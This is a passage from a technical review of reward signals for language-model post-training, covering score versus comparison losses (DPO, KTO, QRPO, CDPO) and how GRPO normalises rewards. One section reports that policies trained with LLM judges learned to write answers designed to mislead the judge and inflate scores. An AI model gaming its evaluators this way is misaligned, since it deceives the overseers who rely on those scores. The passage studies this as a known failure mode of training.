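These benchmarks test only which answer gets the higher score, so an evaluator that scores two answers 5 and 6 gets the same credit as one that scores them 1 and 10. But in training with raw rewards and a KL penalty with $\beta = 1$, the best policy multiplies the odds of the better answer by about 2.7 in the first case and about 8,100 in the second.

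The gaps between scores seem unreliable. Whitehouse and colleagues also trained a judge that is given two answers together and scores both. Its gaps were larger than those of the judge that scored each answer alone, although both judges were trained on the same pairs. The size of a gap therefore depends partly on whether the judge is given the answers together or separately.

Benchmarks can also fail to detect errors in the grades. Afsharrad and colleagues deliberately changed as many as 100% of their training grades by one step, and average accuracy on RewardBench stayed between 80.8% and 84.6%, compared with 84.3% for clean data. They present this as evidence of robustness, and it is evidence that ranking is robust to these errors. It also means that a developer couldn't use RewardBench to check whether annotators had graded the strength of their preferences correctly.

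*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends testing a reward model's calibration and its effect on a trained policy, as well as its accuracy on held-out pairs. A Bradley–Terry model is calibrated if, for example, evaluators prefer the higher-scoring answer about 73% of the time when the reward gap is 1. Calibration would show only that the gaps predict choices, not how much better one answer is, because evaluators can agree as strongly about an obvious spelling mistake as about a dangerous medical error. Predicting grades comes closer to measuring how much better an answer is, but annotators assign grades within a single prompt.

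The scoring judges have the same limitation. *IRPM* rewards a judge for correctly ordering two answers to the same prompt, so this training does not test whether a 7 for a poem means the same as a 7 for medical advice. The only standard shared across prompts is the scale in the judge's instructions, which describes 6 to 8 as "good" and 8 to 10 as "excellent" for every kind of request.

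## Experiments on language models trained from scores and from comparisons

An evaluator that ranks answers well on a benchmark can still give poor results in training, because these also depend on how the loss uses the evaluator's judgments and on which of its errors the policy learns to exploit. Researchers have tested this by training policies on different signals and comparing the results. Most of these experiments are offline: the policy learns from a fixed set of answers instead of generating new ones as in GRPO.

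### Learning from single answers

DPO can't use an answer that has no partner, which rules out much of the feedback that users give. In 2024, two methods removed this limit. The first, *KTO*, trains on thumbs up and down. With its default settings, its loss for an answer with log-ratio $h(y)$ and baseline $z_0$ is

$$1 - \sigma\big(\beta[h(y) - z_0]\big) \text{ if desirable}, \qquad 1 - \sigma\big(\beta[z_0 - h(y)]\big) \text{ if undesirable}$$

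This loss is nearly flat at both extremes, so a label has little effect if the policy has already made the answer far more or far less likely. That limits the damage from wrong labels, but it can also keep the model from learning from difficult examples with correct labels.

Most of the experiments converted comparisons into thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels, marking every winner desirable and every loser undesirable. On this data, KTO matched or beat DPO for models with 1 to 30 billion parameters. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on UltraFeedback, a dataset of chatbot answers scored by GPT-4, solved 53.5% of a set of school maths problems with KTO and 40.0% with DPO. It still solved 50.0% when trained with KTO on only one answer from each pair.

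A simplified version of PPO with an even cruder signal, a reward of +1 for every winner and −1 for every loser, did as well as DPO on all but the largest model. The loss may therefore matter as much as the format of the data. However, Matrenok and colleagues cite later tests on chatbot benchmarks in which KTO did worse than DPO.

A developer who has scores can use KTO by marking answers above some threshold as desirable and giving extreme scores more weight, but this discards much of the information in the scores. The second method, DRO, uses the scores directly. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (2024) trains the policy together with a second function that learns the unknown constant $\beta \log Z(x)$, which DPO removes by subtraction. Training both makes DRO more complex than DPO. DRO beat KTO on UltraFeedback, but the experiments used only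 T5 models, an older family, and the paper describes its evidence as limited in scale and number of tasks.

### Pointwise losses on pairwise data

Researchers call losses like KTO's *pointwise* because each term concerns one answer. The word describes the loss and not the data, and a developer can apply a pointwise loss to ordinary comparisons. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2026), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, tested eight losses on the same binary comparisons. Four were pairwise and four were pointwise:

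$$\text{pairwise, for example: } -\log\sigma\big(\beta[s(y_w) - s(y_l)]\big)$$

$$\text{pointwise, for example: } -\log\sigma\big(\beta s(y_w)\big) - \log\sigma\big(-\beta s(y_l)\big)$$

Here $s$ is a number computed from the policy's probability of the answer, such as DPO's log-ratio. The researchers tuned the learning rate and $\beta$ separately for every loss. With Llama 3.1 8B, the pairwise losses won 19.0% to 21.5% of comparisons on Arena-Hard, and the pointwise losses won 13.5% to 17.3%. With Mistral 7B, every pairwise loss beat every pointwise loss on all three measures. The two kinds of loss differed little on an easy summarisation task, or when a 3-billion-parameter model trained on the harder chatbot data.

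Gorbatovski and colleagues base their explanation on the fact that raising $s$ by the same amount for both answers changes the pointwise loss but not the pairwise loss. Pointwise training therefore uses some of the network's capacity to adjust the general level of $s$ for each prompt, even when the two answers are already in the right order. They suggest that this does no harm on easy tasks, where the network has capacity to spare, and makes no difference on tasks too hard for either kind of loss.

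A comparison contains no information about how good either response is, so the pointwise losses in this experiment add the assumption that every winner is good and every loser is bad. The results show the harm from that assumption. They aren't evidence against training on real scores, because the experiment didn't use any.

The assumption is more reasonable when the winner is a correct solution. Chen, He and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards*, trained Mixtral-8×7B on pairs of answers to reasoning problems. NCA, a pointwise loss, raised the model's average score on eight tests from 56.3 to 57.9, while DPO lowered it to 50.1. During DPO training, the probability of the winning answers fell, which is especially damaging when those answers are correct. The DPO loss can still decrease when this happens, as long as the probability of the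 losing answers falls further.

However, Gorbatovski and colleagues included NCA among their four pointwise losses, and the pairwise losses did as well or better in their maths experiments. NCA's advantage may therefore depend on the dataset or on how carefully the researchers tuned DPO.

### Using the size of the gap

Chen and colleagues also trained on scores. UltraFeedback has four answers to each prompt, which GPT-4 scored from 0 to 10. The usual way to prepare this data for DPO is to pair the best answer with one of the others at random, discarding two answers and all the scores. Their method InfoNCA keeps everything. It converts the scores $r_i$ into target shares $p_i$ and trains the policy so that its log-ratios produce the same shares:

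$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_i \log \frac{e^{\beta h(y_i)}}{\sum_j e^{\beta h(y_j)}}, \qquad p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}}$$

With $\alpha = 1$, scores of 9, 8, 5 and 2 give targets of about 72%, 27%, 1% and 0.1%. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards zero, the best answer's target approaches 100%, whatever the size of the gaps between the scores. In that limit, the loss for two answers is exactly the DPO loss.

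The table compares policies trained from the same 7-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 judged the first two benchmarks and people judged the last.

| Training | MT-Bench, out of 10 | AlpacaEval win rate | Win rate against ordinary DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, best answer against one other | 7.34 | 90.6% | 50.0% |
| DPO, best answer against each of the others | 7.22 | 91.6% | 58.1% |
| InfoNCA, all four scores | 7.63 | 92.4% | 56.9% |
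| NCA, all four scores | 7.52 | 90.3% | 59.4% |

Training on the scores seems to help, but training on more answers per prompt may explain most of the gain. In human evaluation, DPO with all four answers did about as well as the methods that used the scores. InfoNCA with only two answers per prompt got 7.38 on MT-Bench and 90.7% on AlpacaEval, almost the same as ordinary DPO.

Two other methods from 2024 keep DPO's pairs and add the size of the gap. *REBEL* (2024) uses least squares, with the loss

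$$\Big(\beta\,[h(y_1) - h(y_2)] - [r(y_1) - r(y_2)]\Big)^2$$

If one answer scores 2 points more than the other and $\beta = 1$, the training target is a gap of exactly 2 between their log-ratios. DPO has no target gap and keeps pushing the log-ratios apart, though with less force as the gap grows.

The other method, from *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2024), adapts the margin loss for reward models to train the policy directly. It subtracts an offset inside DPO's logistic function, so the preferred answer's log-ratio has to exceed the other's by more when the preferred answer is much better. The offset is the logarithm of the difference between the two scores. On a seven-point scale, a one-point difference gives an offset of 0, because $\log 1 = 0$, and a six-point difference gives an offset of about 1.8.

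The offset helped most when data was scarce. In one test, a classifier scored text for toxicity. With 8,000 or 9,000 pairs, DPO barely reduced the toxicity of the policy's text, while the offset version almost halved it. With 10,000 pairs, DPO came closer to the offset version. The evidence from human scores is weaker. Amini and colleagues trained both versions on summaries that people had rated from 1 to 7, then had GPT-4 compare the results on 100 prompts at each of five sampling temperatures. The offset version won 48% to 62% of the comparisons, depending on the temperature, and 54% on average.

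### Quantile rewards for single answers

Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), the method of Matrenok and colleagues, needs neither a second answer nor a second network. Raw scores make the constant $Z(x)$ impractical to estimate, but with quantile rewards it is a simple integral:

$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{q/\beta}\,dq = \beta\left(e^{1/\beta} - 1\right)$$

With $Z$ known, each answer has its own target, and the loss is an ordinary squared error:

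$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{QRPO}} = \big(q(y) - \beta\log Z - \beta\,h(y)\big)^2$$

The term $\beta \log Z$ is the quantile above which training raises an answer's probability. With $\beta = 0.1$ it is 0.77, so the answer must score at least as high as 77% of the reference model's answers. With $\beta = 0.01$ it is 0.95. In one of the paper's datasets, the better answer in each pair had an average quantile of 0.91 and the worse one 0.45. With $\beta = 0.1$, an answer at 0.91 should become about four times as likely as it was under the reference model, and an answer at 0.45 should fall to about 4% of its original probability. If both answers had a quantile of 0.9, QRPO at this $\beta$ would raise both probabilities, while DPO would still raise the preferred answer's probability relative to the other's.

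The method has three steps:

1. For each prompt, sample a few answers from the reference model and score them.
2. Score the training answer and estimate its quantile from the sampled answers.
3. Train the policy to minimise the loss. It doesn't have to generate anything during training.

In the main experiment, one reward model, ArmoRM, supplied every training signal, so the methods differed in how much of the information in its scores they used. DPO used only which answer scored higher, as did SimPO, a variant of DPO that adjusts for answer length and needs no reference model. REBEL used the difference between the scores, and QRPO used the quantile of each answer's score. The researchers trained 225 models with each method, varying the learning rate, $\beta$, the starting model and the source of the answers, and chose the best using validation data.

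The first four rows show win rates on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length. The last row shows the share of tests passed on LeetCode programming problems, which was also the reward.

| Policy and data | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 47.7% | 49.2% | 46.3% | 50.6% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 39.4% | 47.0% | 39.5% | 49.8% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 42.1% | 44.0% | 40.7% | 44.4% |
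| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |
| Llama 8B, LeetCode | 30.2% | 22.3% | 26.1% | 32.7% |

QRPO clearly outperformed DPO on Llama and roughly matched the best alternatives on Mistral. On LeetCode it led DPO by 2.5 points, with reported uncertainties of 1.0 points for QRPO and 1.4 for DPO. The model passed 20.9% of the tests before this training.

Matrenok and colleagues credit QRPO's results to the extra information in the scores, but REBEL received the exact size of every gap and never clearly beat DPO, which received only the order. On LeetCode, where the scores were most trustworthy, REBEL was four points behind. QRPO's signal discards the size of the gaps between raw scores, and in practice it can be even coarser. On Magpie-Air, the researchers estimated each quantile from a single reference answer, so the estimate could only be 0 or 1. The best policies on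 that dataset therefore learned from what was in effect a binary comparison between the training answer and one answer from the reference model. On UltraFeedback, they used three reference answers, which allows four values.

QRPO's advantage may instead come from giving each answer a fixed target relative to the reference model. Methods that only push two answers apart often make both less likely, and the lost probability can go to answers that the training data never covered. The way targets are set may also explain why pointwise losses failed in one experiment and worked in the other. Gorbatovski and colleagues' losses had to treat the winner of each pair as good, whereas QRPO's labels show whether an answer is better than what the model already produces, so a winner can still get a low target.

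When the training answers came from the reference model itself, performance rose steadily as the researchers added reference answers. When the training answers came from a stronger model, one to three reference answers were enough, presumably because nearly all of the stronger model's answers were better than nearly all of the reference model's.

### Length bias

The format of the signal also affected whether the policies favoured long answers. Matrenok and colleagues examined the best Llama policies trained on Magpie-Air and found that the log-ratios of their answers rose with length for DPO and SimPO, but not for QRPO and REBEL. SimPO showed this preference for length even though its answers were shorter on average.

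The likely reason is that ArmoRM's developers had trained it to counteract length bias in its scores. Matrenok and colleagues conjecture that this correction is lost when a method keeps only which answer won. That would be an advantage of scores, but only when the evaluator is already well corrected. The result also may not extend to every setting. On UltraFeedback, QRPO's Llama policy won 65.6% of comparisons before correcting for length and 49.8% after, which suggests that its answers there were long.

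The experiments don't show how QRPO compares with GRPO, because every method tested learned offline. Quantiles also become less informative as a policy improves. Once nearly all of the policy's answers score higher than nearly all of the reference model's, their quantiles are close to 1, and the developer has to replace the reference model with a newer one.

### Asking people what an improvement is worth

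Reward models supplied the scores in most of these experiments. Whitfill and Slocum, who proved that binary comparisons can't always identify the best model, collected cardinal judgments from people. They showed labellers two answers and asked which was better and the most they would pay to get it instead of the other. In a variant, labellers valued each improvement relative to a reference improvement worth 1.

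Five labellers gave more than 25,000 judgments on prompts from Chatbot Arena and a dataset published by Anthropic. They reported that stating an amount took 6% to 10% longer than choosing a winner. The researchers divided each labeller's amounts by that labeller's standard deviation to put them on a common scale. Each pair in the training data had a single labeller. On a small separate set, the labellers agreed with each other about 67% of the time.

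The amounts $w$ enter training through a method called Cardinal DPO (CDPO), with the loss

$$\big(\beta\,[h(y_w) - h(y_l)] - w\big)^2$$

This is REBEL's loss with a person's stated payment in place of the difference between two rewards.

In the first of three experiments, which tests the idea most directly, Whitfill and Slocum set up pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a labeller to say which model was better overall. The labeller also compared the answers to each prompt and stated amounts. Whitfill and Slocum then used DPO and CDPO to each produce a mixture of the two models. They counted a method as right if it gave more weight to the model that the labeller preferred, or if the labeller was indifferent. In 401 trials, CDPO was right 90.3% of the time and DPO 83.3%.

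The two methods chose different models in only 48 trials. CDPO was right in 44 of these and DPO in 16, so both were right in 12, which implies that the labeller was indifferent in those. In the other 36, CDPO was right in 32. Stated amounts therefore help to settle trade-offs between prompts, at least when the same person states the amounts and judges the result. This is close to the best case for CDPO, since no language model had to learn anything and the experiment used the version of the design that had looked promising in a pilot.

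The second experiment trained a real language model on simulated preferences. A reward model labelled pairs of UltraFeedback answers, giving CDPO the difference between the two rewards and DPO only the sign of that difference. The same reward model then scored the trained policies' answers. CDPO raised the average reward about 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 steps than DPO did after 14,000.

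The same reward model supplied the labels and the final scores, so the experiment shows only that a policy can recover a known reward more efficiently from score gaps than from the winner of each comparison. Even that may depend on the training settings. Matrenok and colleagues also scored their policies with the reward model that had labelled the data, but found that REBEL, which uses the same loss as CDPO, did no better than DPO. They tuned each method separately, whereas Whitfill and Slocum used the same settings for CDPO and DPO, and a given $\beta$ has a different effect in each loss.

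In the third experiment, the same 7-billion-parameter model was trained on the human data. The first four rows show how often the policy's log-ratio was higher for the labeller's preferred answer on held-out pairs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet classified pairs by whether their answers differed mainly in substance or in style.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| All pairs, weighted by amount | 52.8% | 56.7% |
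| Pairs that differ in substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Pairs that differ in style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Win rate on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

The pattern fits the theory, because CDPO did better on the pairs that people valued most and worse on matters of style. But both methods were barely better than chance over all pairs, so neither had learned much about the labellers' preferences. The results changed erratically with $\beta$. At 0.01, CDPO ranked 65.0% of pairs correctly and DPO 50.0%, while at 0.25 both ranked only 34.0% correctly, well below chance.

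Both policies lost the great majority of comparisons on Arena-Hard, winning 5.9% and 3.8%. Whitfill and Slocum correctly describe this as almost 55% more wins, but on about 500 prompts the difference is roughly ten wins and could be due to chance. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two policies scored within half a point of each other.

The labellers also never paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum cite a review in which real and hypothetical payments for other goods were broadly similar. A stated amount may still partly reflect how easily the labellers notice a difference, the same flaw they find in choice frequencies.

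### When the policy learns to exploit the judge

In all these experiments, the evaluator's errors were the same for every method. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, varied the judge instead. They treated a large model, gpt-oss-120b, as a "gold-standard" judge whose verdicts defined quality. They trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9, and used those judges as the reward in GRPO. They used the gold-standard judge to score the resulting policies, but not to train them.

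Some of the smaller judges gave a score immediately. Others had learned from the gold-standard judge's written reasoning as well as its scores, and they reasoned before giving a score. The researchers used each judge's expected score as the reward.

The judges without reasoning failed as rewards. Most policies eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from the judge used to train them, while their scores from the gold-standard judge rose at first and then fell. Larger judges delayed the fall, but neither they nor a KL penalty prevented it. Giving the judge a prompt-specific rubric written by the gold-standard judge didn't help either.

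Policies trained with reasoning judges kept getting higher scores from the gold-standard judge, but when the researchers read the answers, they found that a policy had earned its high scores with answers designed to mislead the judge. GPT-4.1 also overrated these answers when it compared them with another model's on Arena-Hard. The reasoning judges were trained on the gold-standard judge's reasoning and may have learned its weaknesses too, so a policy that learned to exploit one could exploit the other. Reasoning judges trained without that reasoning failed in the same way as judges that didn't reason.

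A judge's agreement with the gold standard on a fixed set of answers didn't predict how the gold-standard judge would score the policies trained with it. After training, the 14-billion-parameter judge without reasoning had an agreement of 87.8 on a scale where 100 is perfect, but it led to policies that the gold-standard judge scored poorly. The 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge had a lower agreement, 85.9, and led to policies that the gold-standard judge scored highly. The finding also weakens the evidence from AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Arena-Hard, which all use language models as judges. A small lead on these benchmarks could mean better answers, or answers that appeal more to judges.

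Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment on a smaller scale with judges that compared answers. Each answer's reward was the share of the other answers in its group that it beat. This takes many more judgments than scoring, and training took about six times as long. As before, the policy trained with the judge that didn't reason exploited that judge, and the policy trained with the reasoning judge learned to mislead other judges as well.

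## Experiments that change only the normalisation

After choosing an evaluator, a developer still has to decide how to rescale its scores. GRPO uses group standardisation by default. Researchers have tried omitting the division by the standard deviation, replacing the scores with ranks, and rescaling several scores separately before adding them. Some of these experiments suggest that the division hurts, and others suggest that it helps.

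### Removing the division

The best-known alternative, Dr. GRPO (2025), keeps the subtraction and drops the division. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* that it drops the division because dividing gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, as the arcsine objective implies. Dr. GRPO also drops a length normalisation that biased models towards longer answers, so comparing it with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the division.

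Li, Zhang and colleagues extend the argument to learned reward models, whose scores can take any value. They treat each reward as the answer's true quality $f_i$ plus noise $\varepsilon_i$ with variance $\tau^2$:

$$r_i = f_i + \varepsilon_i, \qquad \sigma_r^2 \approx \mathrm{Var}(f) + \tau^2$$

Dividing by $\sigma_r$ gives each prompt's rewards a variance of 1, no matter how little of that variance comes from differences in quality. The table shows this for two invented prompts with the same amount of noise.

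| Source of variance | Answers differ in quality | Answers nearly equal |
|---|---|---|
| Quality, centring only | 4 | 0.01 |
| Noise, centring only | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Quality, after dividing | 0.94 | 0.04 |
| Noise, after dividing | 0.06 | 0.96 |

Noise makes up 11% of the variance across both prompts with centring alone, and 51% after dividing. Dividing leaves the proportion of noise within each prompt unchanged, but does harm by giving the second prompt, where the scores are mostly noise, as much influence as the first. This argument assumes similar noise on every prompt. If the reward model were more erratic on some topics, scores on those topics would be widely spread, and dividing would usefully reduce their influence.

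To test the idea, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 10,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations, with eight answers per prompt and a learned reward model. One reward was the reward model's score alone. The other two multiplied that score by a measure of how much an answer differed from the rest of its group, in phrases for one reward and in meaning for the other.

| Reward | Division | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Distinct answers |
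|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | Yes | 48.7% | 61.1% | 2.08 |
| Quality only | No | 52.6% | 68.1% | 2.28 |
| Quality × new phrases | Yes | 48.5% | 65.3% | 2.79 |
| Quality × new phrases | No | 53.8% | 71.9% | 3.59 |
| Quality × new meaning | Yes | 51.6% | 69.7% | 3.35 |
| Quality × new meaning | No | 55.2% | 68.8% | 5.49 |

Any one of these differences in win rate could partly be chance, but five of the six favour removing the division. The gain in diversity is less impressive for the ordinary quality reward. Before training, the model gave 5.28 distinct answers on the same test. Training with the division cut this to 2.08, and removing the division recovered only 0.20 of the loss.

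On maths problems with right-or-wrong rewards, removing the division made little difference. Li, Zhang and colleagues attribute this to these rewards having no noise for the division to magnify. They conclude that the division helps when rewards are reliable and does harm when they are noisy and tightly clustered.

### Win rates for nearly identical images

In *Pref-GRPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) found that reward models often give almost the same score to every image generated from one prompt. When image generators were trained on these scores, the scores kept rising while the images got worse. One reward model led to oversaturated colours and another to unnaturally dark images. The paper attributes this to dividing by the scores' standard deviation, which turns negligible score gaps into large advantages.

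Its remedy is to compare every pair of images in the group and use each image's win rate as its reward. The paper reports less exploitation of the reward model and a 5.84% gain on its own benchmark of how well images match their prompts. But the experiment changes both the normalisation and the evaluator, since it replaces a model that scores images with one that compares them.

GRPO also divides win rates by their standard deviation, so it still magnifies small differences in quality. Suppose four images are almost equally good but the comparisons put them in a clear order. Their win rates are 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, which standardise to −1.34, −0.45, 0.45 and 1.34. Scores of 6.0, 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3 standardise to the same numbers. If win rates worked better, it was probably because the comparisons ordered the images more accurately, or had biases that were harder to exploit.

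### Overconfidence about chance events

Dividing can also do harm when the reward contains no error. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event. If the model predicts $\hat p$, it earns $\log \hat p$ when the event happens and $\log(1-\hat p)$ when it doesn't. The average reward is highest when $\hat p$ equals the true probability $p$, so a model that maximises it should be well calibrated.

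GRPO breaks this property in three steps:

1. The model makes a group of predictions for one prompt, and the evaluator scores them all against the same outcome.
2. GRPO divides the centred rewards by their standard deviation. This is $\sigma_1$ if the event happened and $\sigma_0$ if it didn't, so the expected advantage is approximately

$$p\,\frac{\log\hat p - \mu_1}{\sigma_1} + (1-p)\,\frac{\log(1-\hat p) - \mu_0}{\sigma_0}$$

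where $\mu_1$ and $\mu_0$ are the average rewards for the two outcomes.

3. Once the predictions cluster above 50%, $\log(1-\hat p)$ varies more than $\log \hat p$, so $\sigma_0$ is larger than $\sigma_1$. The division then shrinks the penalty for being too confident more than it shrinks the reward for being right.

A simple approximation shows how far this goes. If a group's predictions lie close together, with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, both logarithms are nearly straight lines over that range. Standardising turns the rewards into $(\hat p - m)/s$ if the event happened and $-(\hat p - m)/s$ if it didn't, so the expected advantage is

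$$(2p-1)\,\frac{\hat p - m}{s}$$

For an event with a true probability of 70%, the expected advantage of a prediction $\hat p$ is $0.4(\hat p - m)/s$, where $m$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's predictions. A higher prediction therefore always gets a higher expected advantage, even when the group averages 95%. Without dividing by the standard deviation, the pressure to raise the prediction is $p/m - (1-p)/(1-m)$, where $p$ is the true probability, and it disappears when the average prediction is correct.

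The experiments match this closely. In a simulation with 20 kinds of event, a model trained with GRPO predicted the highest available probability for every kind that happened more than half the time and the lowest for the rest. The researchers then used data from real gene experiments to train Qwen3-4B to predict whether reducing a gene's activity would strongly affect a cell. Calibration error is the average gap between the predicted probability and how often the event happened.

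| Method | Calibration error, simulation | Calibration error, genes | Accuracy, simulation | Accuracy, genes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.292 | 75% | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.036 | 75% | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 | 75% | 67% |

Accuracy depends only on whether a prediction is on the correct side of 50%, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. In the gene experiment, GRPO's reward on validation data started falling early, so stopping training sooner would probably have limited the damage.

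The same danger applies to judges that learn from single votes to predict what share of people prefer an answer. Such a judge may use a squared-error reward, and Bereket and Leskovec's advantage estimates show a similar bias with that reward. The approximation above gives the same formula for it.

### The case for dividing

The strongest experimental support for the division comes from maths training. Ge treats the division as an adaptive step size and proves that the reward's variance on each prompt limits how sharply the objective can curve there. Training can therefore safely take larger steps on prompts with low variance.

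The proof assumes exact gradients, a simplified policy, one correct answer per prompt, and updates for different prompts that don't interfere with each other. Under these conditions, GRPO has a better guaranteed rate of convergence than centring alone if

$$\frac{5}{2} \times (\text{average standard deviation of the rewards}) < 1$$

The average standard deviation must therefore be below 0.4, the standard deviation for a prompt with a success rate of 20% or 80%. In a training run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the left side fell below 1 early and ended at 0.47. However, the condition compares two guarantees, and a better guarantee doesn't prove that training is faster.

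Ge's experiments therefore matter more than the bound. They compared GRPO with centring alone and with dividing by a single standard deviation for the whole batch. A batch-wide divisor rescales all prompts equally, which helps separate the effect of reweighting prompts from the effect of changing the overall update size.

With Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on school maths problems, all three methods performed alike for the first 100 steps. By step 300, GRPO was ahead of centring alone by about 3 percentage points on easy problems and 7 on hard ones. The lead then narrowed but lasted until training ended at step 500. GRPO also did better than the batch-wide divisor, so the gain didn't come only from larger updates.

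The results for the 7-billion-parameter model depended on the training problems. On a harder set, GRPO again did best, but this was a single run. On a set the model could already mostly solve, the three methods' final results differed by no more than the normal variation between runs. This fits the theory, because dividing by the standard deviation can speed up learning only if that deviation differs between the unsolved prompts. It may also help explain why Li, Zhang and colleagues saw little effect in maths.

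Ge also proposes a way to keep the division without changing the objective. The method, IS-GRPO, samples each prompt with probability proportional to its standard deviation $\sigma_i$, then divides that prompt's update by $\sigma_i$. On average the two factors cancel:

$$\sum_i \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j} \cdot \frac{\nabla p_i}{2\sigma_i} = \frac{1}{2\sum_j \sigma_j}\sum_i \nabla p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the success rate on prompt $i$. The result points in the direction that raises the average success rate fastest, as with centring alone, but training spends more of its samples on prompts where the answers differ. On the mostly solved set, IS-GRPO did better than centring alone, most clearly early in training. In practice the standard deviations are estimates, so the factors cancel only approximately.

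Developers can also skip prompts with low reward variance. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang, Gui and colleagues (2026) studied agents that act over several turns. They sorted prompts into six groups by reward variance and measured how much the reward and the other training terms contributed to the updates. The reward's contribution shrank as the variance fell, while the contribution from the KL penalty and a bonus for varied output stayed the same. On low-variance prompts, the penalty and bonus can therefore dominate and push the model towards reasoning that ignores the prompt.

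Their filter ranks prompts by variance and keeps the highest until they account for a chosen share of the total. It improved performance in planning, maths, web navigation and coding. On right-or-wrong tasks, however, it may drop some of the hard problems that the division would emphasise, because a problem the model solves once in 16 attempts has a variance of only 0.06, compared with 0.25 for one it solves half the time.

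### Keeping only the ranks

*GOPO* replaces the standardised scores with ranks. In a group of $G$ answers, the answer in place $k$ gets the advantage

$$A = 2 - \frac{4(k-1)}{G-1}$$

With eight answers, the advantages are 2, 1.43, 0.86, 0.29, −0.29, −0.86, −1.43 and −2, whatever their scores. The argument for this is that reward models learn from comparisons, so their ordering of answers should be more reliable than the gaps between their scores.

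The experiments used Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, trained on three tasks: summarising posts (TL;DR), chatting (UltraChat) and following instructions. On the instruction task, where a program checks the answers, the 1.7-billion-parameter model reached higher scores with GOPO than with GRPO, and in fewer steps. On the other two tasks, GPT-5 compared the answers from GOPO and GRPO after equal numbers of training steps. The table shows GOPO's win rate, averaged over three sampling temperatures.

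| Model | TL;DR, all checkpoints | TL;DR, final | UltraChat, all checkpoints | UltraChat, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 55% | 56% | 51% | 52% |
| Qwen3-4B | 53% | 51% | 53% | 54% |
| Qwen3-8B | 57% | 56% | 53% | 57% |

GOPO's lead is consistent but small, and part of it may come from larger updates. *GOPO* calculates how much random variation each method's advantages add to the gradient, measured by its squared size:

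$$\frac{\text{noise}_{\text{GOPO}}}{\text{noise}_{\text{GRPO}}} = \frac{4(G+1)}{3(G-1)}$$

For groups of eight this is $36/21$, or about 1.7, because GOPO's advantages are larger by a factor of $\sqrt{1.7}$, or about 1.3 on average. Both methods used the same learning rate. Common optimisers such as AdamW cancel most of a constant factor in the gradient, but larger advantages still weaken the KL penalty relative to the reward. GOPO's policies did move away from the reference model faster, so comparing the methods after equal numbers of steps favours GOPO.

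GOPO also reached GRPO's best validation reward in roughly half as many steps. When GPT-5 compared GOPO at that earlier point with GRPO at the end of training, GOPO won only 50% to 53% of the time, so most of its benefit seems to be faster training. Updates 1.3 times as large would save only about a quarter of the steps, so step size may not explain the whole speedup. A fairer test would multiply GRPO's advantages by 1.3 or compare the two policies at the same KL divergence.

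Both methods also give every prompt about the same total weight, however close its scores are. The experiment therefore compares ranks with standardised scores and doesn't show whether ranks would beat centring alone.

### Ranks did worse for images

An image study found the opposite. Wang, Ermon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pairwise Preferences*, trained the image generator Stable Diffusion 1.5 on fixed sets of up to 30 images per prompt. A reward model, PickScore, scored each image, and the method turned the scores into weights:

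$$w_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\alpha}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\alpha}} - \frac{1}{N}$$

Here $N$ is the number of images and $\alpha$ sets how strongly the weights favour the best ones. Training makes images with positive weights more likely and those with negative weights less likely, while a penalty limits the change. In the rank-only version, evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1 replaced the scores. Another version used only the identity of the best image.

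The table gives results on two of the study's five automatic measures: the reward model used in training and an independent one.

| Training signal | PickScore | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 21.24 | 0.17 |
| Ranks only | 21.73 | 0.58 |
| Best image only | 21.94 | 0.78 |
| Full scores | 21.99 | 0.81 |
| Full scores with random noise added | 21.76 | 0.70 |
| Full scores, penalty five times stronger | 21.73 | 0.53 |

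Ranks did worse than full scores on all five measures. Wang, Ermon and colleagues conclude that score gaps contain useful information, but losing the gaps can't be the main reason ranks did poorly, because recording only the best image also discards every gap, along with most of the order, and it came close to full scores. Full scores with heavy noise also beat noise-free ranks on all five measures, even though the noise disturbed the order of the images as well as the gaps.

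The strength of the training signal may explain more. Replacing the scores with ranks scaled from 0 to 1 changes how sharply $\alpha$ separates the images, by an amount that depends on the length of the list. If $\alpha$ stayed at its main setting of 0.05, the best of four images would get nearly all the positive weight, while the best of 30 would get only about twice as much as the second best. Keeping the full scores but making the penalty five times stronger lowered the results almost as much as using ranks did, although that run may have used fewer test prompts. Differences in signal strength may therefore have exaggerated the benefit of ranks in *GOPO* and their harm in the image study.

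### Several criteria at once

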